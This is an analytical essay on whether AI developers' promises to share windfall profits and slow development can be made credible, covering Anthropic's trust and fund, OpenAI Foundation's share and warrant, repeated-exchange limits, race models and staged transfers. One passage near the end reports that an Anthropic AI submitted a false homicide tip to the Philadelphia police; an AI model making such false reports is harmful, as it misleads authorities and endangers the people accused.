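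The public also cannot go to court to make the trustees do their job. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes lawyers who said that the company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

One advantage of the trust in a crisis is that Anthropic has planned for losing the Class T share to somebody who doesn't care about its mission. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. Once the founders' share and most of the founders are gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer couldn't replace them all at once. But staggered terms would equally slow down a public-spirited buyer trying to remove directors who had broken a promise.

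### The OpenAI Foundation's special share

The OpenAI Foundation also controls its company through a special share, called Class N (not to be confused with Anthropic's Class N shares, which are ordinary shares without votes). *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) explains that this share is separate from the Foundation's 26 percent stake. The Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the company's directors and make its safety decisions.

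Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation has both control and a claim on the profits, so it loses money if the company cheats it. It could also turn its stake into cash for the public without giving up its power to stop an unsafe release. Bracy, who campaigns for tighter control of OpenAI, thinks investors have not understood this arrangement. Her coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose what the arrangement could cost them.

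The weakness is that the two boards overlap, so control has passed to a different legal body but mostly stayed with the same people. If the company wanted to sell its best system to an affiliate at a low price, the Foundation's two independent directors couldn't outvote the other nine. Anthropic's trustees are at least a separate group from the directors they elect. Requiring most of the Foundation's directors to have no role in the company would do more to make the promise credible than a larger stake would.

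OpenAI could also try to change the terms. Fortune quotes one critic who would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement because this structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. The states could refuse, but millions of future shareholders would then stand to gain from the change.

### When a government blocks the transfer

The government of the country where an asset is held can stop its transfer, even if the developer is willing to pay and a trustee is ready to receive it. The Indian government did this with vaccines in 2021. COVAX, an international programme to supply poorer countries with Covid vaccines, relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. Gavi, the alliance that managed COVAX's purchases, had helped finance production in advance.

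In March, as infections surged in India, the Indian government halted large exports. By mid-May COVAX was about to deliver its 65 millionth dose, but UNICEF estimated that it should have delivered at least 170 million by then. The Serum Institute didn't resume deliveries to COVAX until late November. It had a contract and a working factory, and it had accepted money to expand, but the doses were in India, where the government wanted them for its own people.

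A promise to give foreigners access to AI is open to the same risk. The US order of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models within hours, and a developer that had promised those models to hospitals in Kenya would have had to break its promise. A government that needed computing capacity in a war could cut off foreign users for much longer. Shares and money are easier to protect because a developer can move them in advance. But its home government might tax the transfer heavily, forbid foreigners to hold the shares, or require a fund to spend its income at home.

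Putting the collateral abroad exposes it to another government. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, which Russia had placed with them because they seemed safe. A fund meant for people in many countries would be safer if it divided its assets among several of them, so that no single government could block everything. It should also hold mainly money and tradable shares, because a right to use a model running on American servers would lose value if the US government restricted access.

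## Repeated exchange between developers, governments and rivals

A developer that has handed nothing over may still pay if it wants its dealings with the recipient to continue. Each year, a government might provide a developer with permits, electricity and contracts, and the developer might give the public a share of its profits in return. This differs from a reputation with the whole market, where lenders who exclude a defaulter are usually reacting to what it did to somebody else, so they have to hear about the default and care about it. A government that deals with the developer every year notices a missing payment at once and can stop its side of the exchange without anyone's help.

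An agreement sustained by repeated exchange is self-enforcing, so it doesn't need a court. This makes it attractive for a promise that may come due after the developer has become too powerful for courts to enforce it.

### The most a developer would pay

Suppose that each year the government provides services worth *v* to the developer, and the developer then decides whether to pay *p*. If it ever refuses, the government stops providing the services for good. Let *δ* be the weight the developer puts on next year compared with this one. By refusing, it saves *p* now. From next year on it loses *v* − *p* every year, which adds up to *δ*(*v* − *p*)/(1 − *δ*) in today's terms. It therefore pays only if

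*p* ≤ *δ*(*v* − *p*)/(1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to

*p* ≤ *δv*

In effect, the developer is paying now for next year's services, which are worth a little less to it because it has to wait for them. This is the earlier condition *sW* ≤ *P* when the only penalty is losing the relationship.

Suppose *δ* is 0.9 and the home government's services are worth $120 billion a year to the developer, because no other country offers anything comparable. The developer would pay up to $108 billion a year. Then another country builds power plants and offers similar services worth $80 billion a year. The home government's services are now worth only $40 billion more than the alternative, so the developer would pay up to $36 billion. If the developer had promised $100 billion a year, it would keep the promise until the other country made its offer, and then break it.

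It would even refuse to pay $38 billion for services it values at $40 billion. Refusing saves $38 billion immediately, while continuing the exchange brings a net gain of only $2 billion a year from next year, worth $18 billion today.

If the developer can see the change coming, it stops paying in full before the change happens. For example, if everyone knows that the other country's power plants will open next January, the developer will pay at most $36 billion this December, although it has just received services worth $120 billion.

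### What ends the exchange

Repeated exchange cannot sustain a promise if the parties know when the exchange will end. Nobody lends to a country that will soon stop needing loans, because it would have little reason to repay. A deal that depended on President Trump personally would end in January 2029, when his term ends.

An uncertain end is less damaging than a known one. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance each year that a new government will cancel the deal whatever the developer does, *δ* falls from 0.9 to 0.675. The most it would pay for services worth $120 billion then falls from $108 billion to $81 billion. A law that both main parties support would therefore sustain larger payments than one president's promise.

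A single large gain can also outweigh everything the developer expects from the relationship later. If the services are worth $120 billion a year and the payment is $100 billion, the developer gains $20 billion a year from the relationship, worth $180 billion in total. If it owed $300 billion in one exceptionally good year, it would keep the money and give up the relationship. The Windfall Clause makes such years more likely, because its rates rise with profits. A cap on each year's payment would help, though the public would then receive less in the best years. A safety promise has the same weakness if one release could put a developer permanently ahead, because the developer would then have little to fear from its partners.

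The developer may also stop needing its partner. Its AI might help it build power plants faster or design its own chips, and either would reduce *v* even if no other country made an offer.

The government's threat to end the relationship for good is slightly doubtful, because after a default both sides would be better off resuming it. In Kletzer and Wright's model, lenders resume only on terms that take away what the borrower gained by defaulting. A government could similarly insist on the missed payments, with interest, before restoring anything it had withdrawn.

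### Mines, factories and the obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargains between foreign investors and governments go out of date, a pattern that became known as the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds a mine, it can still go elsewhere, so the government offers it low taxes and few conditions. After building the mine, the company can't move it, and the government asks for more. Chile, for example, bought majority stakes in its largest American-owned copper mines in the late 1960s and nationalised them in 1971. It deducted past "excess profits" from the compensation, which at first left the owners with nothing for the biggest mines.

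*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) works out what agreement a company and a host government would both keep without a court. The government can seize the company's investment, but it then loses all later investment. The company invests too little at first and more over time, in some cases approaching the level that would be best if contracts were enforceable. The government's share grows while the company's expected future returns decline, as Vernon had observed.

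The company can risk more later because the government's rewards are closer by then. Suppose a government expects $10 billion a year from a mine, starting in the fifth year, and values each year's payment at 90 percent of the previous year's. Those payments are worth about $66 billion to the government in the first year and $100 billion in the fifth. If it would lose all of them by seizing the mine, the company can safely keep about $66 billion of equipment there in the first year and $100 billion in the fifth.

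A developer that has promised to share a windfall is in the government's position, because it is the party that may later be able to keep everything. Thomas and Worrall's analysis implies that its partners should give it little at first and save its largest rewards for later. Under a windfall promise, the developer instead gets goodwill, permits and investment early, and its obligations come at the end.

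The comparison with mining has limits. A mining company can punish a government by cancelling its next mine, but the public may have no similar way to punish a developer. A developer can also copy a model to another country if it has data centres there to run it, while a copper deposit cannot be moved.

Developers are also at risk, because a government may raise its demands after they have paid or built something. A developer that has spent $200 billion on data centres in one country can't move them elsewhere. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift its safeguards when Claude was already running on the military's classified systems.

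In the example with services worth $120 billion, suppose the government has been collecting $100 billion a year and announces that it will demand $115 billion from next year. That is above the limit of $108 billion, so the developer will refuse. If the government foresees the refusal, it won't provide next year's services. The developer then has no reason to pay even the $100 billion due now, and an arrangement that was good for the government ends.

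The Windfall Clause is exposed to this because it counts profits before tax. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that governments might raise corporate taxes sharply once AI profits appeared. If the clause took 50 percent of the highest slice of profit, and the government taxed it at 60 percent with no deduction for the gift, the developer would owe 110 percent of that slice. The essay proposes counting profits after tax.

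Companies may invest too little if they expect a state to change the terms, Fioretti, Iaria and colleagues write in *Sovereign Hold-Up and Technology Adoption* (2022), a study of the North Sea. They add that causal evidence for this is scarce because a state's ability to commit itself usually coincides with other factors that affect investment.

Courts now handle part of this problem. In *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, Sauvant and Wells (2021) argue that governments can no longer easily renegotiate mining and oil contracts, because international agreements protect investors. These treaties protect foreign companies from governments, so they would not protect the public if a developer defaults, or an American developer from pressure by the US government. Sauvant and Wells advise governments to provide for future events in the original contract. A public body could follow that advice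 by agreeing with a developer in advance what happens if taxes rise, or if the developer moves its profits or computers abroad.

### How a Windfall Clause could slow a race

Developers also deal repeatedly with one another, and each has reason to fear what a rival will do if it gets ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether competing firms would sign a Windfall Clause and whether it would make them more careful. It builds on an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

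In this model, each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The winner's safety is the chance that the world avoids a disaster. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the firm with the highest score wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Otherwise, winning is worth 1, and losing is worth less, depending on the firms' "enmity", which is how much they dislike each other's success. If enmity is 0.5, a rival's safe victory is worth 0.5 to the loser.

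Suppose two firms know that one is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader picks a safety level of 0.4, the highest at which its rival won't try to overtake it, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. The rival could overtake by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, which would give it a 20 percent chance of a prize worth 1. If it stays behind, it has a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is equally good. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would cut its own safety and win.

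Now suppose both firms have signed a Windfall Clause, and each values a dollar given to good causes at 80 cents, whoever gives it. Losing becomes less painful because some of the winner's profits go to causes the loser likes. The rival has less to gain by overtaking, and the leader can afford to be safer. Bova and colleagues' formulas give these results:

| Share of the windfall pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Value of the race to the leader | Value to the rival |
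|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 percent | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50 percent | 72 percent | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65 percent | 100 percent | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both firms gain from even the largest pledge, because a smaller prize they will probably receive is worth more than a large one that a disaster will probably destroy. Owning shares in a rival has a similar effect. Google owns about 13 percent of Anthropic, so it has less reason to race recklessly against the company.

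To get firms to sign, Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins. That way, no firm risks giving away its profits while others keep theirs. In their standard example, two firms that don't yet know who will lead would both pledge the entire windfall if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. Firms become more willing to pledge as the race gets more dangerous, for instance because more firms enter it.

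Once firms learn who is ahead, the leader in the table would like to cut a 100 percent pledge to 65 percent, but would still rather keep the full pledge than have no clause. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw, which seems too optimistic. A leader far enough ahead can be perfectly safe and still win, so the clause costs it money without benefiting it. In their standard example, the leader is that far ahead about 56 percent of the time. A developer with such a lead is also the one most likely to earn a windfall and to be hard to force to share it.

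The model also assumes that the winner pays what it pledged. With a 65 percent pledge, the winner could raise its payoff from 0.87 to 1 by keeping the money, and because the firms race only once, it would face no punishment in a later round. Bova and colleagues recognise that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings, and they answer that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit. Firms probably do have this incentive, but it doesn't give them a way to commit.

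Doubts about payment would also undo much of the gain in safety. If both firms think a winner is only 50 percent likely to honour the 65 percent pledge, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 100 percent to about 55 percent. A Windfall Clause has to be credible before the race ends to make the race safer.

### Whether a clause would give managers more power

The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that a Windfall Clause could make the race worse, because managers might control where the money goes. Suppose a chief executive owns 10 percent of a company with profits of $1 trillion. Without a clause, the executive's share is $100 billion. If a clause gives away half the profits and the executive chooses the recipients, that share falls to $50 billion, but the executive can also direct $500 billion to favoured causes. Many technology executives are politically active and disagree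 with one another, so some might race harder to control that money or to stop a rival from controlling it. The essay also argues that a clause would reduce any share of the winner's success that the losers received through their own investments.

The objection is strong because it applies to a specific assumption in Bova and colleagues' model, that every firm values a gift equally whether it wins or loses. Suppose instead that executives value a dollar given by their own firm at a full dollar but a dollar given by a rival at only 30 cents. A 50 percent pledge would then reduce the chance of avoiding disaster from 40 percent, its level in the example without a clause, to 33 percent.

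One reader of the essay pointed out that the original proposal would pay the money into a trust outside the developer's control. The author replied that no firm known to have made such a pledge had set up a legally binding trust, and that managers would probably have great influence over its design. The reader also suggested letting shareholders distribute the money in proportion to their holdings. The author agreed that this would weaken the incentive to race, but thought it might make the clause pointless for shareholders who already gave to charity, since they could give less elsewhere. Oversight by the board would help less, because many technology companies have boards full of the founders' friends.

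The essay proposes that all firms choose the same beneficiaries in advance, but by late 2026 they had rival plans. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes three, under which Anthropic's money would go through its own fund, OpenAI's through the US government, and Elon Musk's directly to the public. Musk has pledged to give every American child a share of SpaceX in 2027, at a cost of about $10.5 billion. He hasn't explained how this would work, and VandeHei and Allen note his history of spectacular promises that go unfulfilled. But giving each child one share would leave him very little discretion. The objection applies much more to Anthropic's fund, since the company owns it and had not named its recipients.

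### Promises that depend on rivals

A promise to slow down is easier to keep if rivals slow down too, so developers could each promise to do so as long as the others do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already makes some delays depend on what competitors do, but those competitors have promised Anthropic nothing in return.

Dario Amodei's proposals combine promises that Anthropic makes alone with restraint that would need everyone. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps in September:

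- Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. This needs government support, partly for legal reasons.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Amodei then proposed a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI systems, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He called Anthropic's actions in the meantime "voluntary and unilateral".

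Because Anthropic's steps aren't conditional, a rival loses nothing by ignoring them. They could still start an exchange if others respond. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. That is encouraging, but accepting evaluators is a small sacrifice compared with losing months of progress. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so a developer that slowed down alone for half a year might lose its place.

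Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practices to compete for staff and customers, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a leading company also pushes its rivals to build more powerful systems faster. Rivals may also be suspicious because, as Karpf pointed out, Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit that preserves the current order suits the leader best, so rivals might agree to it only in exchange for something.

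On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind. They say every leading developer should be willing to commit to never building superintelligence if the alternative is losing control of it. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

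The closest thing to a joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

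The accord calls for companies to have controls but doesn't require them to slow down, which makes it much easier to agree on. The industry had discussed at least three pacing proposals by October, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to accept one.

### Whether anyone would notice a breach

Reciprocal promises work only if each side can see what the others are doing. Suppose two developers agree to slow down for two years. Either could earn an extra $5 billion a month by secretly speeding up. Once the other noticed, both would race for the rest of the two years, and the cheater would earn $2 billion a month less than if it had kept the agreement. If the other developer notices after one month, the cheater gains $5 billion and then loses $46 billion. If it notices after a year, the cheater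 gains $60 billion and then loses $24 billion. The cheater comes out ahead if it can hide the cheating for at least seven months.

Some breaches would be obvious much sooner. Everyone can see when a company releases a model, and suppliers and investors would probably notice a very large new data centre. Outsiders would find it far harder to see how a developer uses an unreleased model inside the company, for example to help build the next one. A secret breach of this kind would be the most valuable to the developer, since it could speed up all later progress.

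OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A shared measure would make promises easier to compare, but someone would have to check which models existed, because a developer could report a weaker model's score without disclosing a stronger one.

Embedded evaluators could do this. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he considers them the key to verifying any promise about pacing. For a reciprocal promise, however, a developer's rivals must also trust its evaluators. A developer that chooses its evaluators, pays them and can dismiss them could also keep them from seeing the most sensitive work. It would be better if a public body chose the evaluators and they had to report any breach to the other developers without revealing technical secrets.

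### Who would punish a breach

If one developer breaks a joint promise to slow down, the obvious response for the others is to speed up. This threat is believable because they would have strong reason to carry it out. But speeding up would restore the danger the agreement was meant to prevent, and would also hurt developers that had kept their word. If six developers sign and each is 90 percent likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply is only about 53 percent, so an agreement that collapses after any single breach would probably not last long.

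A narrower punishment would fall only on the cheater. The others could shut it out of shared safety research or refuse to sell it computing capacity. Such a refusal would be powerful, because Google rents computers to some of its rivals and Nvidia sells chips to most of them. But companies that jointly slow their work or refuse to deal with a competitor may break competition law. Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver so that developers can coordinate. A waiver for safety could also protect agreements to keep prices high or newcomers out, so it would need narrow terms and a regulator's supervision.

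Governments could punish a breach without that problem. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to block new models that pass certain thresholds unless their safety and security improve to match. A developer would then have less to fear from a careless rival, at least within the United States. The rule would not cover Chinese developers, although Amodei mentions a new hotline between the US and Chinese governments for reporting AI incidents.

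By October, the US government had already begun to go beyond the voluntary accord. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had submitted a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, VandeHei and Allen report. The White House then declared that companies must report such incidents and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". The demand was reasonable, but it came three weeks after the companies had signed an accord that left them to police themselves. Developers deciding whether to join the next agreement will have to consider that the government may add to it later.

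Courts could also make a developer pay for damage caused by its breach. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that developers should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Both think liability is necessary but insufficient. It probably works best for moderate harms, because a developer can't pay more than it owns, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

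## Staged commitments that transfer gains before power shifts

A yearly exchange stops working once the developer no longer needs its partner. A developer that expects this could keep its promise in stages, so that it owes little or nothing by the time nobody can enforce the promise. The clearest account of why timing matters comes from research on war.

### Why a coming shift in power spoils a promise

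James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both would do better to agree on the likely outcome beforehand. One of his answers is that a rising state would like to promise a declining one that it won't exploit its future strength, but it will gain by demanding more once it is stronger. The declining state foresees this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

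In this account, both sides judge each other correctly, and the rising state doesn't have to be unusually greedy. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Russia might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that it would not push too hard in the Balkans, but he calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

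For example, suppose a developer makes $1 trillion a year in profit and its government could try to take it over. The government has an 80 percent chance of winning today, and the struggle would permanently destroy a fifth of the profits, whoever won. Acting now is therefore worth an average of $640 billion a year to the government. Next year its chance of winning will fall to 30 percent. From then on, the developer could expect $560 billion a year from a struggle and will accept no less, which leaves the government at most $440 billion a year.

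If the government values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, acting now is worth $6.4 trillion to it. Waiting is worth less than $5 trillion, even if the developer hands over all of this year's profits. So the government acts, although both sides would have preferred a deal in which the developer paid $700 billion a year forever.

A deal would be possible if the government's chance fell by less than 30 points. It would also be possible if the 50-point fall were spread evenly over five years, but the developer would have to hand over nearly all its profits during those years. Governments seldom seize companies outright, but the same reasoning applies to milder steps, such as imposing a heavy tax early because the government doubts it could impose one later.

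Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength, since doing so may prevent an attack. In nineteenth-century Europe, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A developer that transferred part of its future gains early could similarly give its government less reason to act against it. Other governments may be worried too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, applies Fearon's argument to states that fear a rival will develop superintelligence first.

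### Dividing an exchange into steps

Economists have studied whether people who can't bind themselves to a large exchange can still complete it in small parts. In *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991), Anat Admati and Motty Perry considered two partners who take turns paying for a project that is worthless until it is finished. Neither can recover what it has paid, so each would rather wait for the other. The partners finish some projects by paying in small amounts over time, but they abandon others that are worth more than they cost. They do better if they only pledge money at first and pay once the pledges cover the whole cost. Bova and colleagues' version of the Windfall Clause, which takes effect only if every competitor signs, resembles such a pledge. But the difficulty with a windfall promise is collecting the money, and a pledge still leaves someone to do that.

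Joel Watson studied partners who don't know whether they can trust each other. In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), they fix in advance how the stakes will grow. Trustworthy partners can then cooperate, however suspicious they are at first, as long as the first stakes are small enough. In *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), the partners can revise the plan, and they still start small. Starting small limits what an honest partner loses if the other cheats at the beginning.

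*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) analyses two sides that can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. Permanent transfers of shares or money fit this model because they cannot be taken back. Cooperating leaves the side that does it worse off and the other better off. Neither side can undo its earlier steps, so it can punish cheating only by withholding later ones. Each side must therefore always have something left to withhold, so the two cannot cooperate fully from the start.

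Suppose two developers agree to move 100 researchers each, permanently, from improving their products to safety work that both can use. Each researcher moved costs the company $1 million a year in lost progress and is worth $2 million a year to its rival. If both companies value a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain this year, the fastest plan they will both follow has each move 44 researchers first, then 25, then 14, then 8, with the total approaching 100 but never reaching it. A company that skipped the first step would save $44 million a year, but it would lose the net gain from the later steps, which is worth just as much.

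Lockwood and Thomas find that when costs and benefits change smoothly, cooperation stops rising before it reaches the best level. In a 1999 working paper with the same title, they add that very patient players come close to the best result but don't attain it.

A staged plan can unravel if both sides know which step is last, because the other side will have nothing left to withhold if that step is skipped. For the same reason, nobody lends to a country that will soon stop needing loans. The plan can survive if a court or government can still punish a failure to take the last step. A developer that has promised a fixed amount will eventually reach a last payment, so it has to make that payment while it can still be punished for not paying.

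### A payment schedule for a falling penalty

In a simple example, a developer has promised the public $100 billion. Defaulting would cost it $100 billion today, but that penalty falls by $20 billion a year as the company grows stronger, reaching zero after five years. Whenever a payment is due, the developer compares its unpaid balance with the penalty, so the promise is safe only if the balance never exceeds the penalty. The table compares equal payments with payments that start small and grow. Amounts are in billions of dollars and ignore interest.

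| Date | Penalty for default | Still owed (equal payments) | Payment due | Still owed (rising payments) | Payment due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| After 1 year | 80 | 80 | 20 | 95 | 10 |
| After 2 years | 60 | 60 | 20 | 85 | 15 |
| After 3 years | 40 | 40 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| After 4 years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| After 5 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal payments, the developer never gains by defaulting. When the last payment is due, refusing to make it would still cost the developer $20 billion. If every payment were due a year later, the penalty would be zero by the last one, and the developer would keep the money.

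If payments rise over time, the developer does best to pay $30 billion on the first three dates and then refuse the remaining $70 billion, at a cost of $40 billion. After three on-time payments, the public might have concluded that it could trust the company. The Windfall Clause has a rising schedule, because its rates increase as profits grow.

Nobody can know how fast the penalty will fall, so a cautious schedule would pay out sooner than the forecast requires. To guard against every later penalty being half as large as expected, the developer would have to pay $60 billion today and $10 billion on each of the next four dates.

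No schedule can secure more than the developer would lose by defaulting today. If the developer had promised $1 trillion and could lose only $100 billion by defaulting, the remaining $900 billion would need some other protection.

### What can move before the profits exist

Before it earns the profits it promises to share, a developer can hand over shares, a say in its decisions, access to its models or computing capacity. Computing capacity and model access lose value quickly. A public body that received 100,000 chips in 2027 would own outdated machines a few years later, and a licence to use one year's best model would soon be worth little. To preserve the transfer's value, the developer would have to keep delivering new chips or models, and those deliveries would depend on its goodwill. Shares suit a distant windfall better, because they gain value along with the company unless it finds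 a way to strip them of that value.

But shares that the developer has not yet transferred gain value too, which changes the schedule. Suppose it has promised 10 percent of its shares, the company is worth $1 trillion and its value doubles every year, while the penalty falls as before. If it transferred 2 percent today, the remaining 8 percent would be worth $160 billion a year later, twice the penalty for keeping them. It has to move much faster than that:

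| Date | Company's value | Penalty for default | Largest share it can still owe | Transfer due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10 percent | 6 percent |
| After 1 year | $2 trillion | $80 billion | 4 percent | 2.5 percent |
| After 2 years | $4 trillion | $60 billion | 1.5 percent | 1 percent |
| After 3 years | $8 trillion | $40 billion | 0.5 percent | 0.375 percent |
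| After 4 years | $16 trillion | $20 billion | 0.125 percent | 0.125 percent |

The faster a developer expects to grow, the more it has to transfer at the start. But Anthropic and OpenAI have each adopted a clause that transfers extra shares only after the company has grown.

### Anthropic's extra 2 percent

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is to start with 5 percent of the company's shares. Anthropic says its board can add another 2 percent "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline", which could mean two things.

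If each step requires a 50 percent rise on the step before, the first five thresholds are 1.5, 2.25, and about 3.4, 5.1 and 7.6 times the baseline. A tenfold rise would pass all five and bring the fund to 15 percent. If Anthropic instead measures every step against the original baseline, the thresholds are 1.5 times, 2 times, 2.5 times and so on. A tenfold rise would then reach 18 thresholds and bring the fund to 41 percent.

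| Company's value, as a multiple of the baseline | Fund's share if steps compound | Fund's share if steps use the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 percent | 7 percent |
| 2 | 7 percent | 9 percent |
| 5 | 11 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 | 15 percent | 41 percent |
| 25 | 19 percent | 101 percent |

If the undisclosed baseline were the $965 billion valuation from May, the two readings would differ by about $2.5 trillion after a tenfold rise.

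The published wording fits the second reading better, because it refers to a set baseline and doesn't mention resetting it. But that reading has absurd results if the company grows enough. After a 25-fold rise, the fund would be due more than the whole company. From about 12 times the baseline, further growth would lose the other shareholders money, because the fund's share would grow by more than the company's value did. Anthropic probably intends compounding steps or a cap. Until it publishes the details, 15 percent is the safer estimate.

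"Value" is also ambiguous. If it means the company's total market value, Anthropic can increase it by selling new shares, without making any existing share worth more. Selling $117 billion of new shares would add about 12 percent to a baseline of $965 billion.

The board's discretion matters more than any of this. Nobody can demand the extra 2 percent, so the board can decline every time without breaking a promise. The company is also stronger and its shares are worth more by the time of each decision. Even if the board approves a step, the shares go to a fund that Anthropic owns.

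The clause has one advantage over the Windfall Clause. Its steps could arrive years before a large windfall, because investors pay for expected profits and a company's value usually rises well before its profits do. Anthropic could make better use of this by giving the shares for the first five steps to an independent trustee now, to be returned if the company hasn't grown enough by an agreed date. The trustee would then already hold the shares for the public when Anthropic became powerful.

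### The OpenAI Foundation's warrant

OpenAI made its largest transfer first, giving the Foundation a 26 percent stake when the recapitalisation closed in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued that stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. The remaining transfer is a warrant, a right to buy shares in the future at a price set in advance.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation receives extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it receives more shares the further the price is above that threshold.

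OpenAI has promised "significant" additional equity without saying how much that is, as Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. A tax filing offers a clue. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. If those rights are the warrant, a standard option-pricing formula suggests that it covers shares equal to somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of the company. (This assumes 4 percent interest and a share price that varies by 40 to 60 percent a year.)

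At the lower figure, and if the Foundation takes its gain in shares instead of paying the set price in cash, the warrant would bring these amounts:

| Rise in the share price by 2040 | Extra shares, as a percentage of today's total | Value of the extra shares |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | None | None |
| 11-fold | 0.9 percent | $50 billion |
| 20-fold | 5 percent | $500 billion |
| 40-fold | 7.5 percent | $1.5 trillion |

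The warrant is a contractual right, so it doesn't depend on the board's generosity as Anthropic's extra steps do. But its payout depends on the share price in October 2040. If the shares reached 30 times their 2025 price in 2035 and fell back to nine times by 2040, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant. If the price stayed high, OpenAI would owe the Foundation hundreds of billions of dollars in shares all at once, when the company might be worth more than $5 trillion and have little to fear from a court.

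Critics thought the Foundation received too little. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Mowshowitz's argument that a fair deal would have given the Foundation more than half of the company. Even if the total was fair, ordinary shares would have been a more reliable form of payment. For $26.8 billion, the Foundation could have received about another 5 percent of OpenAI immediately. On the lower estimate of the warrant's size, those shares would be worth more than the warrant unless the share price rose more than 20-fold. OpenAI would also have nothing left to deliver in 2040.

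### Releasing permissions step by step

Staging can also support promises about safety, but here the enforcer is the one who grants permission or resources gradually. A government could let a developer train a model up to a certain size, then use it inside the company, then sell it to a few customers and finally to everyone, with an inspection before each step. Or it could release computing capacity in instalments. Either way, a developer that broke its promises would risk losing the next step.

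Permissions have an advantage over payments because a government can take most of them back. In Lockwood and Thomas's model, cooperation grows slowly because neither side can reverse a step. A government that can suspend a licence or disconnect rented computers can punish bad conduct directly, so it can risk larger steps. The public is best protected if the developer's transfers are permanent and the government's permissions are revocable. Permission to publish a model's weights is an exception because nobody can recall the copies, so it should come last, if at all.

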